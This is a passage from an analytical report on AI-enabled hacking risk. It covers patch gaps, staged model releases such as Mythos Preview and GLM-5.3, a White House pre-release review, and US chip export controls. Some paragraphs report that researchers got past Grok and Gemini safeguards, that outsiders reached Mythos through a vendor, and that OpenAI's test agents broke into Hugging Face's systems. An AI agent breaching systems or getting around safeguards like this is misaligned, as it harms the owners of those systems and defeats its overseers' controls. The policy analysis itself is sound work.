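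The patch gap changes the table's result for Firefox. Firefox users had 78 days to spare for a flaw that Mozilla began looking for in April, but the lead no longer matters for a fix that becomes public after attackers have GLM-5.3. Installation takes 30 days and writing an exploit takes two, so some users are exposed for up to 28 days. If Mozilla released every fix within a week, they would still be exposed for up to 16 days.

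A defender with a lead should publish as many fixes as possible early. A fix published in April had more than four months to reach users before anyone could download GLM-5.3, though a skilled attacker could have exploited the flaw sooner by hand or with a public model such as Opus 4.6. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, which was shorter than the median wait for a Firefox release, so Firefox's developers had little time to use what Z.ai's security partners found.

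Using the lead to fix flaws also creates a risk for people who cannot update, because a published fix lets attackers look up a flaw they would otherwise have had to discover. A power company that updates its equipment once a year may be in more danger for most of that year. But if the flaws are left unfixed, an open-weight model would probably find many of them within months. Publishing is usually better when most users update quickly. The choice is much less clear when most of the affected machines are old industrial ones, and in that case the manufacturer could help its customers disconnect or shield the equipment before publishing the fix.

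Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until release and release them faster. Mozilla has already moved its smaller releases from monthly to roughly weekly. But keeping fixes private conflicts with how volunteers on open-source projects normally work, which is to discuss and review changes in public, and a rushed fix gets less testing. Xiao and colleagues suggest preventing whole classes of flaws instead, by rewriting important programs in languages that rule out common memory errors. This leaves no patch gap for the flaws it prevents, but rewriting an old program can take years.

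### Do defenders win in the long run?

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers have had the advantage because a large program has too many possible weaknesses for its developers to check, while an attacker needs only one. AI could remove that advantage. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called the flaws "finite" and thought defenders could now find them all, according to The Next Web. An elite human researcher could have found every flaw that Mozilla had seen Mythos Preview find, which suggests that stronger models may not keep finding entirely new kinds of flaw.

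If Holley is right, a developer can check all new code with the best available model before releasing it. Attackers with an older or equal model would then find little that the developer had missed. Mozilla plans to scan changes as its engineers make them. The lead would matter less and less for that program, because its developers would have only new mistakes to fix.

There is already some evidence that lasting improvements work. Mozilla changed Firefox's design to block a method researchers had used to escape one of its protective layers. When AI agents later searched Firefox for flaws, they tried that method many times and failed.

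Assessments of whether AI favours attackers or defenders have gone out of date quickly. In March 2026, Ben Asher and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It produced only two crude exploits in several hundred attempts costing about $4,000. They thought this gave defenders an advantage, but expected it to be short-lived. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later.

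The opposing argument is that fixes don't protect systems that nobody updates. As jyn puts it, a repaired version of Linux does not help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. Hardware flaws can last even longer because, as Ee and Kraprayoon note, affected chips may stay in service for decades. Cheap AI labour also exposes hospitals and local utilities that skilled attackers used to ignore, without making their systems easier to repair.

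*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious flaws announced in October 2026, which people in the industry called "Black October". Security teams were strained, but Lambert saw this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were repairing flaws. Lambert also expects the number of discovered flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. A wave of announcements fits both sides of the argument, because it means that developers are repairing more software but also gives attackers more fixes to study.

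Mozilla's argument is convincing for programs that have paid developers and update themselves, and it may prove right for some of them within a few years. It does not apply to a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has stopped supporting it. Owners of such machines will have to replace them, disconnect them from the internet, or limit what an intruder can reach. They can also keep backups and practise working without the machines. None of this requires access to a frontier model or knowledge of a particular flaw, so owners can start before the next lead begins.

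### Biological defences take years

In biology, laboratory work makes the attacker's preparation time *P* much longer than in hacking, but defences are slower too. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval, which was exceptionally fast. Billions of people then had to receive a dose, which takes far longer than sending out a browser update. A five-month lead would cover less than half of the development time alone.

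Much of the defence therefore has to be ready before anyone knows which disease to expect. Toner suggests vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better outbreak detection. Toner also suggests checking who orders custom-made DNA and what they order. This makes *P* longer by denying attackers materials, so it can help even after the model has spread. It needs wide participation, though, or attackers will order from a company that does not check.

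Toner thought the buffer for known diseases had already begun when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating biological threats. The open-weight GLM-5.2 has since come close to the leading models on biology tasks, so the difficulty of laboratory work now probably protects people more than the lead in AI does.

China's experience with Covid-19 shows what happens when a country gains time and does not use it well. Ee and Kraprayoon recall that strict controls kept the virus largely out of the country for about two years. But China's vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones, and too few elderly people took them. When the government lifted the controls, a wave of deaths followed.

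## How should a developer with a short lead time its releases?

Holding back a dangerous model protects people only until attackers can get a comparable one without safeguards. Meanwhile, customers do without a better model for ordinary work, and the developer loses sales of a model it has already paid to train. Security teams that the developer has not approved to use the model must look for flaws in their own systems with weaker tools.

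A staged release reduces these drawbacks by giving the model to selected users first and widening access over time. The developer should usually give defenders access as soon as it can vet them. Deciding how long the public should wait is harder.

### When does further delay stop helping?

Suppose that a public release without safeguards would cause an amount of harm *h* each month, that safeguards would prevent a share *s* of it, and that a month of delay costs *c*. Waiting another month is worthwhile as long as

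(1 − *s*) × *h* > *c*

If *h* is 100 and *c* is 20, the developer should wait until its safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the developer can use them to identify what could end the wait. Better filters raise *s*, and repairs lower *h*. *h* also falls almost to zero once attackers can download an equally good model, because they no longer need the developer's.

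Delaying a release further therefore stops helping once the safeguards are good enough or a comparable model is available without safeguards. It also does little good if neither the developer nor the defenders use the time.

A developer can correct some mistakes after releasing a closed model. The Next Web reports that the research group Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on almost any request. The developers can still repair those safeguards. With an open-weight model, *s* is close to zero and the developer cannot correct anything after release. AISI calls the result "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An open-weight developer therefore has more reason to wait before publishing.

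Developers have to guess when a comparable model will appear. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models would need about six months from April 2026 to catch up at finding flaws. In Williams's *Anthropic & OpenAI split on cyber AI release strategy* (2026), Edward Wu, who runs the security company Dropzone AI, expected attackers to get similar capabilities over the following 12 to 18 months. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

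Stamos's estimate of the lead came closest. GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks by itself, was free to download 140 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, followed after 211 days. Overestimating the lead is more dangerous than underestimating it, because defenders may schedule their repairs for after it ends.

A rival's closed model can also make a delay less useful. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The OpenAI model completed AISI's 32-step network attack as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. After that release, attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had little need for Mythos Preview.

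### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text. In February it released only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in steps, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. But two researchers at Brown University had published their own version of the full-sized model in August, so the last two months of delay protected people very little.

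In 2026, Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger. On 7 April it limited Mythos Preview to the roughly fifty members of its Project Glasswing programme, whose founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. After that, the model would cost members $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written.

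Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to release equally capable models later, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous answers. It planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Their sectors included power, water and healthcare, which the original group had hardly covered. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect over 100 million people.

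Joining eight weeks later greatly reduced what these organisations could do. The original group had 140 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, and the June group had 84. If, as in the earlier browser example, finding and repairing a flaw takes 44 days and attackers need two days after the release to prepare, the June group had 42 days to get a repair installed. If power and water companies update their equipment every three months, on dates spread evenly over the year, about 46% of them would have installed it in time. An April start would have left 98 days, enough for all of them.

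GLM-5.3 may be weaker than Mythos Preview, so the real deadline may have been K3.1 Pro's release in November. In that case the June group also had enough time, but nobody could have known that in June. Anthropic had a good reason to start with technology companies, because a water company cannot install a patch that the software's maker has not written. Still, the makers of industrial equipment should have been in the first group, because their customers take the longest to update.

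The US government may have contributed to the wait. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* says the administration reportedly opposed an earlier plan to add 70 organisations. The article also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. This happened within about five weeks of the announcement, when the programme had only about fifty members, so restricting access did not keep every outsider out even for that long. But using a model through someone else's access is much less serious than stealing its weights, because the developer can cut it off.

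On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on. It reserved Mythos 5 for selected organisations. A US export control order interrupted access to both models that month.

A week before releasing Fable, Anthropic had written that it lacked safeguards robust enough for such a model and knew of no other developer that had them. It may have been about to finish them or may have accepted a lower standard. The results were encouraging, since Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable through August, although it can report only what it detects.

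The restricted preview therefore gave defenders nine weeks in which the public had no Anthropic model of this strength. The safeguards on Fable 5 then preserved part of that advantage until open-weight models caught up. If Anthropic had instead kept the public waiting until GLM-5.3 was free to download, ordinary customers would have lost another 77 days of use. The safeguards seem to have held, so that would have been a large loss for a small gain in safety.

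### Wider access, a short delay and missing data

Other developers restricted different things.

| Developer and model | What it restricted | How long the restriction lasted | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Public access to a model of this strength | 63 days | Early repairs and time to build safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4-Cyber | Access for people it had not verified | No fixed end | Thousands of defenders with a specialised model |
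| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | The whole release, then access beyond selected organisations | Selected organisations got access on 3 September | More safety testing |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | The weights | 11 days | A short head start for security partners |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | The weights, and hacking material in the training data | 12 days for the weights; the data cut is permanent unless someone retrains the model | A lower hacking score |

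OpenAI gave far more people access than Anthropic did. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies security professionals before giving them stronger tools. By April 2026, thousands of individuals and hundreds of corporate teams could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work. Williams reports that OpenAI calls this "democratised defence" and expects a large group of vetted users to improve security faster than a small one.

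A larger group is also more likely to let an attacker in. Suppose each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of misusing the model or losing control of an account. The chance of at least one such failure is then about 5% a month with 50 members and about 95% with 3,000. A developer running a programme of that size has to assume that some attackers will get in, and must rely on monitoring to catch them quickly.

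That risk is reasonable for a model that is modestly better at hacking, since each attacker gains little before the developer closes the account. It is harder to justify for a model that can take over a company network by itself. GPT-5.4-Cyber was probably weaker than Mythos Preview, so the two companies' choices differed less than the sizes of their programmes suggest.

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra. It slowed the release to add safety tests, then began with selected organisations. Private testing can improve a model's safeguards, but defenders such as hospitals can't use the model to repair their systems until they have access. Caution was still useful even though GLM-5.3's weights were already public when Astra appeared, because Astra was far better at turning flaws into working attacks. Unrestricted access to it would have helped attackers a lot.

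Z.ai had less control over what would happen after its release. It says on its *GLM-5.3* model page that the model's hacking skills grew faster than it expected as it expanded the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 exploitation tasks within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and promised the weights in two weeks. The technology site noze reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early.

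During those 11 days, selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400, according to Axios. But the delay was too short for most repairs to reach users. Under the earlier assumptions, a browser's developers need 74 days to find and repair a flaw and get the new version installed, so Z.ai would have had to wait about ten weeks to protect browser users. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, a stronger Chinese model, exactly ten weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so Z.ai would have been publishing its weights at about the same time.

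Z.ai could still sell access to GLM-5.3 through its own service while it held back the weights. Delaying the weights costs an open-weight developer much less revenue than keeping a closed model off the market, and may even bring in customers who would otherwise run the model themselves. The delay does more harm to defenders who need to keep their data on their own machines.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their models that are best at hacking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned three days after GLM-5.3's launch that open-weight models with such skills could "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells a competing product, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems a few weeks earlier, but Anthropic's tests later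 supported the warning. Pre-release safety tests can protect people only if a bad result can stop the release. Z.ai set the date for publishing the weights when it launched the model, which suggests that it did not expect its tests to stop their release.

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about hacking from its training text and simulated practice environments, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the released version solved 81.0% of tasks on the company's test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

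The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Moonshot launched the two models 99 days apart, so at that average pace the missing 9.5 points equal about 16 days of progress. This comparison is rough, since the last few points on a test are often the hardest to gain. The version without cuts failed about one task in ten and the released version about one in five, which could matter more in a long attack where every step has to work.

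Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. Constantin reports that DeepSeek measured its own open-weight V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest of these open-weight models on this test without the cuts, which kept it below V4.1-Flash, a model attackers could already use. But K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so the cuts did not prevent a large increase in what attackers could do there.

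Filtering has an advantage over refusals because a user can't restore missing knowledge by rephrasing a request. A determined group could still retrain the model on hacking data, but that takes more work than removing refusals. Filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders, including the organisations with old and neglected software that Moonshot thinks open-weight models could help. If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, removing dangerous data and giving defenders several weeks' early access would protect people more than either alone.

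### Who chooses the defenders?

Critics of staged release object to the power it gives the developer. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that Mythos Preview had given a private company powerful exploits for almost every well-known software project. Anthropic also decided whose software to check first. Several of the companies it chose sell security products or cloud computing, and they got a head start over smaller competitors as well as criminals.

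A public release would take away Anthropic's power to choose which defenders get access, but it would also give the exploits to criminals. A government could choose the defenders, though it might favour its own agencies or political allies, and it has its own uses for unknown flaws. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run such work. That would be better than leaving the decision to a company that profits from it. Until such a body exists, developers could publish their admission criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company.

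The number of organisations left out is a more practical problem. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after the June expansion, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools. Just Security names schools, hospitals and utilities among those that cannot afford good defences. It expects many organisations to move to cloud services run by a few companies with early access, which would improve security but make those companies even more powerful.

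A small organisation can benefit from Glasswing without joining it. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, a school that runs Linux can install the fix. It therefore makes sense to give the first places to developers of widely used software. But this doesn't help a hospital with a program that only a few hospitals use, or a utility whose old equipment no longer gets fixes. Anthropic didn't open its three levels of access to applications until October, several weeks after GLM-5.3 became free to download, so many small defenders got vetted access only after the attackers' wait had ended.

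Foreign governments have the same problem on a larger scale. Just Security reports that European officials asked why a private American company was making decisions that affected their countries' security. Chinese and Russian companies had even less prospect of early access, and could reasonably fear that the United States or its allies would use the models against them in the meantime. According to Just Security, this is likely to push Chinese developers to catch up faster, including by distillation, so a restricted release may shorten the lead it depends on.

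Delaying a release also widens the gap between the models a developer's staff can use and those available to the public, unless the developer slows its development too. During the delay, the developer can use the unreleased model to write code and help build the next one. Outside researchers cannot test the model for problems, and voters and lawmakers may not know what it can do.

Announcing a model's abilities before releasing it solves part of this problem. Anthropic published details of what Mythos Preview could do, and AISI tested it, which gave even organisations without access some warning. But the announcement did not reduce Anthropic's own advantage. To do that, a developer would have to restrict how its employees use a model before release, which the US government has now asked companies to do.

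### The White House's review before release

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and does not authorise a compulsory licence. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government uses a classified test of hacking skill to decide which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

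An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for review, and some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). For a developer with a lead of four to seven months, a 90-day review would use up between 43% and 75% of that lead, while a 30-day review uses up between 14% and 25%.

Even a 30-day review could hurt defenders if trusted partners can't use the model until it ends. Under such a rule, Project Glasswing's original members would have had 110 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out instead of 140. The government could avoid this by letting companies that maintain critical software start work during the review. Agencies' need to check a model before its public release is a weak reason to keep it from a vetted team at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation.

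The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers would limit their employees' access during the review, store the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. These rules would temporarily narrow the internal lead. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, so employees could use a model freely for months before the restrictions began.

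The framework covers closed models that have the latest capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It was also unclear who would count as a trusted partner and whether foreign governments could qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system and asked whether it would stop developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, AISI might lose the chance to test an American model before release.

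Secrecy makes the problem of choosing defenders worse, because a hospital that Anthropic rejects can't challenge rules it has never seen. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The government has good reason to keep the hacking tests classified, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding who may apply for early access or how long a review can last.

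The framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release. A voluntary American system was never likely to reach the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese, though the exemption looks backwards because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not an open-weight one. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called the framework the wrong tool for models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

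Reviewing only American open-weight models would also achieve little at present. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest of them, trails K3.1 Pro by about three months, so withholding it would rarely deny attackers anything they could not already download. This would change if an American company published a model better at hacking than every Chinese one. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry in August they were considering including open-weight models. A sensible rule would cover any model whose release would noticeably improve on what attackers can already download.

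In the meantime, the exemption may help Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that it could boost Chinese open-source companies. If a review delays an American model by 30 days but not its Chinese competitor, a four-month lead in public availability shrinks to three months. The American developer would still have the stronger model, but its customers would have less time with it before a free alternative appeared.

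## Do controls on AI chips lengthen the lead?

The White House's review can delay only American models. To slow Chinese ones, the United States relies mainly on export controls, which are legal limits on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or people. These controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and they probably lengthen the American lead by a few months. But Chinese developers have had so many ways around them that the results so far are a poor test of what strict controls would do.

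### How fewer chips become a longer lag

A developer needs chips to train models, run experiments and answer customers' requests. If it has too few, a larger training run leaves fewer for testing new methods or serving customers, and fewer customers means less money for the next model.

A chip shortage slows research less than proportionally, because doubling the number of chips does not double the rate of discovery. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If so, a Chinese developer that lost half its chips would work at about 70% of its previous speed, and would need about eight and a half months to do what had taken six.

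The catch-up formula gives a similar figure at first. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, halving a follower's compute adds two to four months to its lag. In the formula, the falling compute requirement eventually makes up for the missing chips, but in the other calculation research stays slower and the follower falls another two and a half months behind every half-year.

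A ban on new chips takes time to have much effect because the old ones keep working. Suppose American developers have 900 units of compute, Chinese developers have 100, and both totals double every year. If the Chinese developers then get no new chips, they still have 100 units a year later, while the American developers have 1,800. The ratio grows from 9:1 to 18:1 in the first year and to 36:1 in the second. A customer who rents chips, by contrast, can lose access to all of them on the day the contract ends.

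Export controls can restrict both the chips China buys and the equipment it needs to make its own. The most advanced machines for printing circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML, so the United States needs Dutch cooperation to restrict them. Equipment controls take years to affect AI because factories can keep using the machines they already own. Without equipment controls, a ban on American chips would mainly send Chinese customers to domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

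### What the rules allow

The United States relaxed its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. Under the January rule (Federal Register, 2026), the Commerce Department decides case by case whether to license exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Previously, it presumed that it would refuse. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines its speed with the precision of its calculations. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the seller must show that the exports will not delay American orders.

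Total shipments of each product to China also cannot exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Licensed sales on that scale would narrow the compute gap, although the chips would be older. Sales of more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, still face a presumption of refusal, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

Renting chips was much easier. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that export rules did not cover cloud computing. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a foreign data centre.

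The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. That is about 570 chips at January's performance limit, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot stay under 12 million TPP by dividing its work among them.

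The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American buyers. It took effect on 19 November, but data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

The AI Overwatch Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Representative Brian Mast introduced it in December 2025 to let Congress oversee sales of AI chips to adversaries, according to FDD Action's endorsement, *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department already refuses sales of these chips by default, so the act would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy by itself.

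The annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which together cover chips and the machines that make them (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). China had objected in July, when lawmakers moved to add the measures to the bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

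### How large is the compute gap?

Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1, and another estimate is about 11 to 1. The two may differ because they count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad differently. For example, if American companies own 110 units of compute and Chinese companies own 10, the ratio is 11 to 1. If the Chinese companies rent two of the American units, American companies can use 108 units and Chinese companies can use 12, which is 9 to 1. Estimates can also differ because analysts have to guess the number of smuggled chips, or because they count chips as of different dates.

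| What is compared | Approximate ratio | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese AI compute (Parrack) | 9 to 1 | How each country divides its compute among companies |
| The same comparison, higher estimate | 11 to 1 | The same |
| A leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart (Parrack) | 3.5 to 1 | Everyone else's compute |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and that of Z.ai and MiniMax combined (Epoch AI) | Over 10 to 1 | Larger Chinese companies, such as Alibaba |
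| Nvidia's and Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 | 25 to 1 | Chips made earlier or by other companies |
| The same comparison for 2027 | 50 to 1 | The same |

The compute ratio between individual developers is more useful for predicting a lag than the ratio between countries, because American compute is divided among several competing laboratories and many cloud customers. With a ratio of 9 and costs falling tenfold a year, the catch-up formula gave a lag of nine to eleven months, depending on whether the follower's compute doubles each year or stays the same. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5, it gives five to six and a half months, close to the lags that testers have measured. This weakens the case that Chinese developers must have had a large hidden advantage, such as distillation, to stay so close.

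The last two rows of the table come from an analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire estimated that Huawei would produce about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's percentage can fall even if its output grows. For example, if Huawei's output grows by 50% while Nvidia's triples, the percentage halves.

These percentages do not mean that China has only 4% of American compute, because Chinese companies also use American chips that they bought, smuggled or rented, and chips from other Chinese makers. But if Huawei produces so little, cutting off foreign chips would remove far more compute than Huawei could replace within a year or two.

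### Smuggled and rented chips

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China. The case involved servers worth about $2.5 billion, which shows that smuggling can reach a large scale but not how much of the equipment Chinese developers used.

Renting chips leaves more records than smuggling them because a data centre has a known location and a contract with its customer. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times. McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that the White House has said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, the strongest open-weight model of July 2026 was trained on chips that the controls were meant to keep from its developer.

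It is less clear whether such arrangements broke the law. The November rule describes the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies, but Morrison Foerster thinks some of those statements could be challenged. Under the 2009 opinion, an operator could have imported the chips legally and then rented them to a Chinese customer. An operator that lied about who would own the chips would have a much weaker defence.

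Chinese developers can also make up for missing chips by distilling American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents. The review found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, partly to offset the chip controls. Tighter controls therefore give Chinese developers more reason to distil, and the controls' effect depends partly on how well American companies protect their models.

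### Have the controls worked so far?

The simplest argument against the controls is that the American lead shrank while they were in force. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead when the controls began in October 2022. The lead fell to months, and after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models in July 2026, it seemed to be only weeks.

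Both figures in that comparison are doubtful. The three-year figure was a guess, and Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of seven months since 2023. The "weeks" figure came from first impressions of Kimi K3, which British and American testers soon found far behind at hacking. McGuire put China six to eight months behind at the end of July. The evidence better fits a lag that has stayed at several months than one that has collapsed.

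A steady lag still shows that the controls did not give the United States a growing lead, though they may have kept Chinese developers from catching up completely. The controls were also loose for most of this period. A company that could rent the chips it was not allowed to import faced higher costs and some inconvenience, but it still had access to them.

The compute gap is not clear evidence for the controls either, because American companies have more money to spend and would probably own more chips under any rules. Smuggling is better evidence, because few people would take the legal risk of smuggling chips that Chinese companies could easily buy. It suggests that Chinese companies want more American chips than they can get legally, but it does not show how much more progress they would have made with those chips.

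Chinese executives also describe compute as their main constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Such statements can be self-serving, since a chip shortage excuses a weaker model and helps justify a request for state support. But the executives are also admitting a weakness that Beijing would rather play down, and their behaviour supports what they say. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing foreign compute would at least double the time between its major releases, which is a more specific claim but comes from anonymous sources.

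Z.ai's GLM-5.5 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of chip controls from other causes of delay. The company had planned to release the model, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. According to people quoted by The Business Times, better American protection against distillation had already contributed to the delay, and the new chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

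Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and said that a new design let it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters with only 750 billion. If that is even partly true, the chip shortage has pushed the company to use compute more efficiently, and it will keep those gains if the controls end.

### Could the lag grow to nine months?

In late November 2026, some reporters expected the lead to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described a lead of three to six months stretching to nine because the United States was closing off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time.

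Lengthening the lead from six months to nine is plausible, but the catch-up formula implies that Chinese developers would have to lose roughly 45 to 60% of the compute they use. Chinese companies don't publish how much of their compute they rent abroad, so outsiders can't tell whether the November rule will remove that much.

Less frequent releases could have a similar effect. If Moonshot went from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every year, the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. That would add three months to the company's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller, because other Chinese companies release models in the meantime.

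Early signs suggest that Chinese customers are leaving foreign data centres. The Business Times reports that operators in Asia have approached American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November. The new rule could explain the fall, but so could other factors. If American companies rent the chips that Chinese companies give up, the compute gap will widen by more than the Chinese loss alone.

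The first models of 2027 will be poor evidence of the rule's effect. Their developers will have done much of the training before it took effect, and existing rental arrangements can run until mid-February. Models that start training after that will be a better test, so a clear result is unlikely before the second half of the year. By then, developers may have found new ways around the rule, such as spreading work over several unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, though this is an inefficient way to train a large model.

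Chip controls would probably give defenders against hacking less extra time than the forecast suggests. The controls may slow the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models, but they do not affect Amazon's Ergo, which is only about three months behind those models in general capability. If Chinese developers slow down by more than that, American models will become the strongest available to attackers.

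Even three more months of lead would matter to owners of industrial equipment. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a lead of eight months instead of five would give every site that updates twice a year time to install a repair. The share of sites updating once a year that could do so would rise from 30% to 54%.

### The long-term cost

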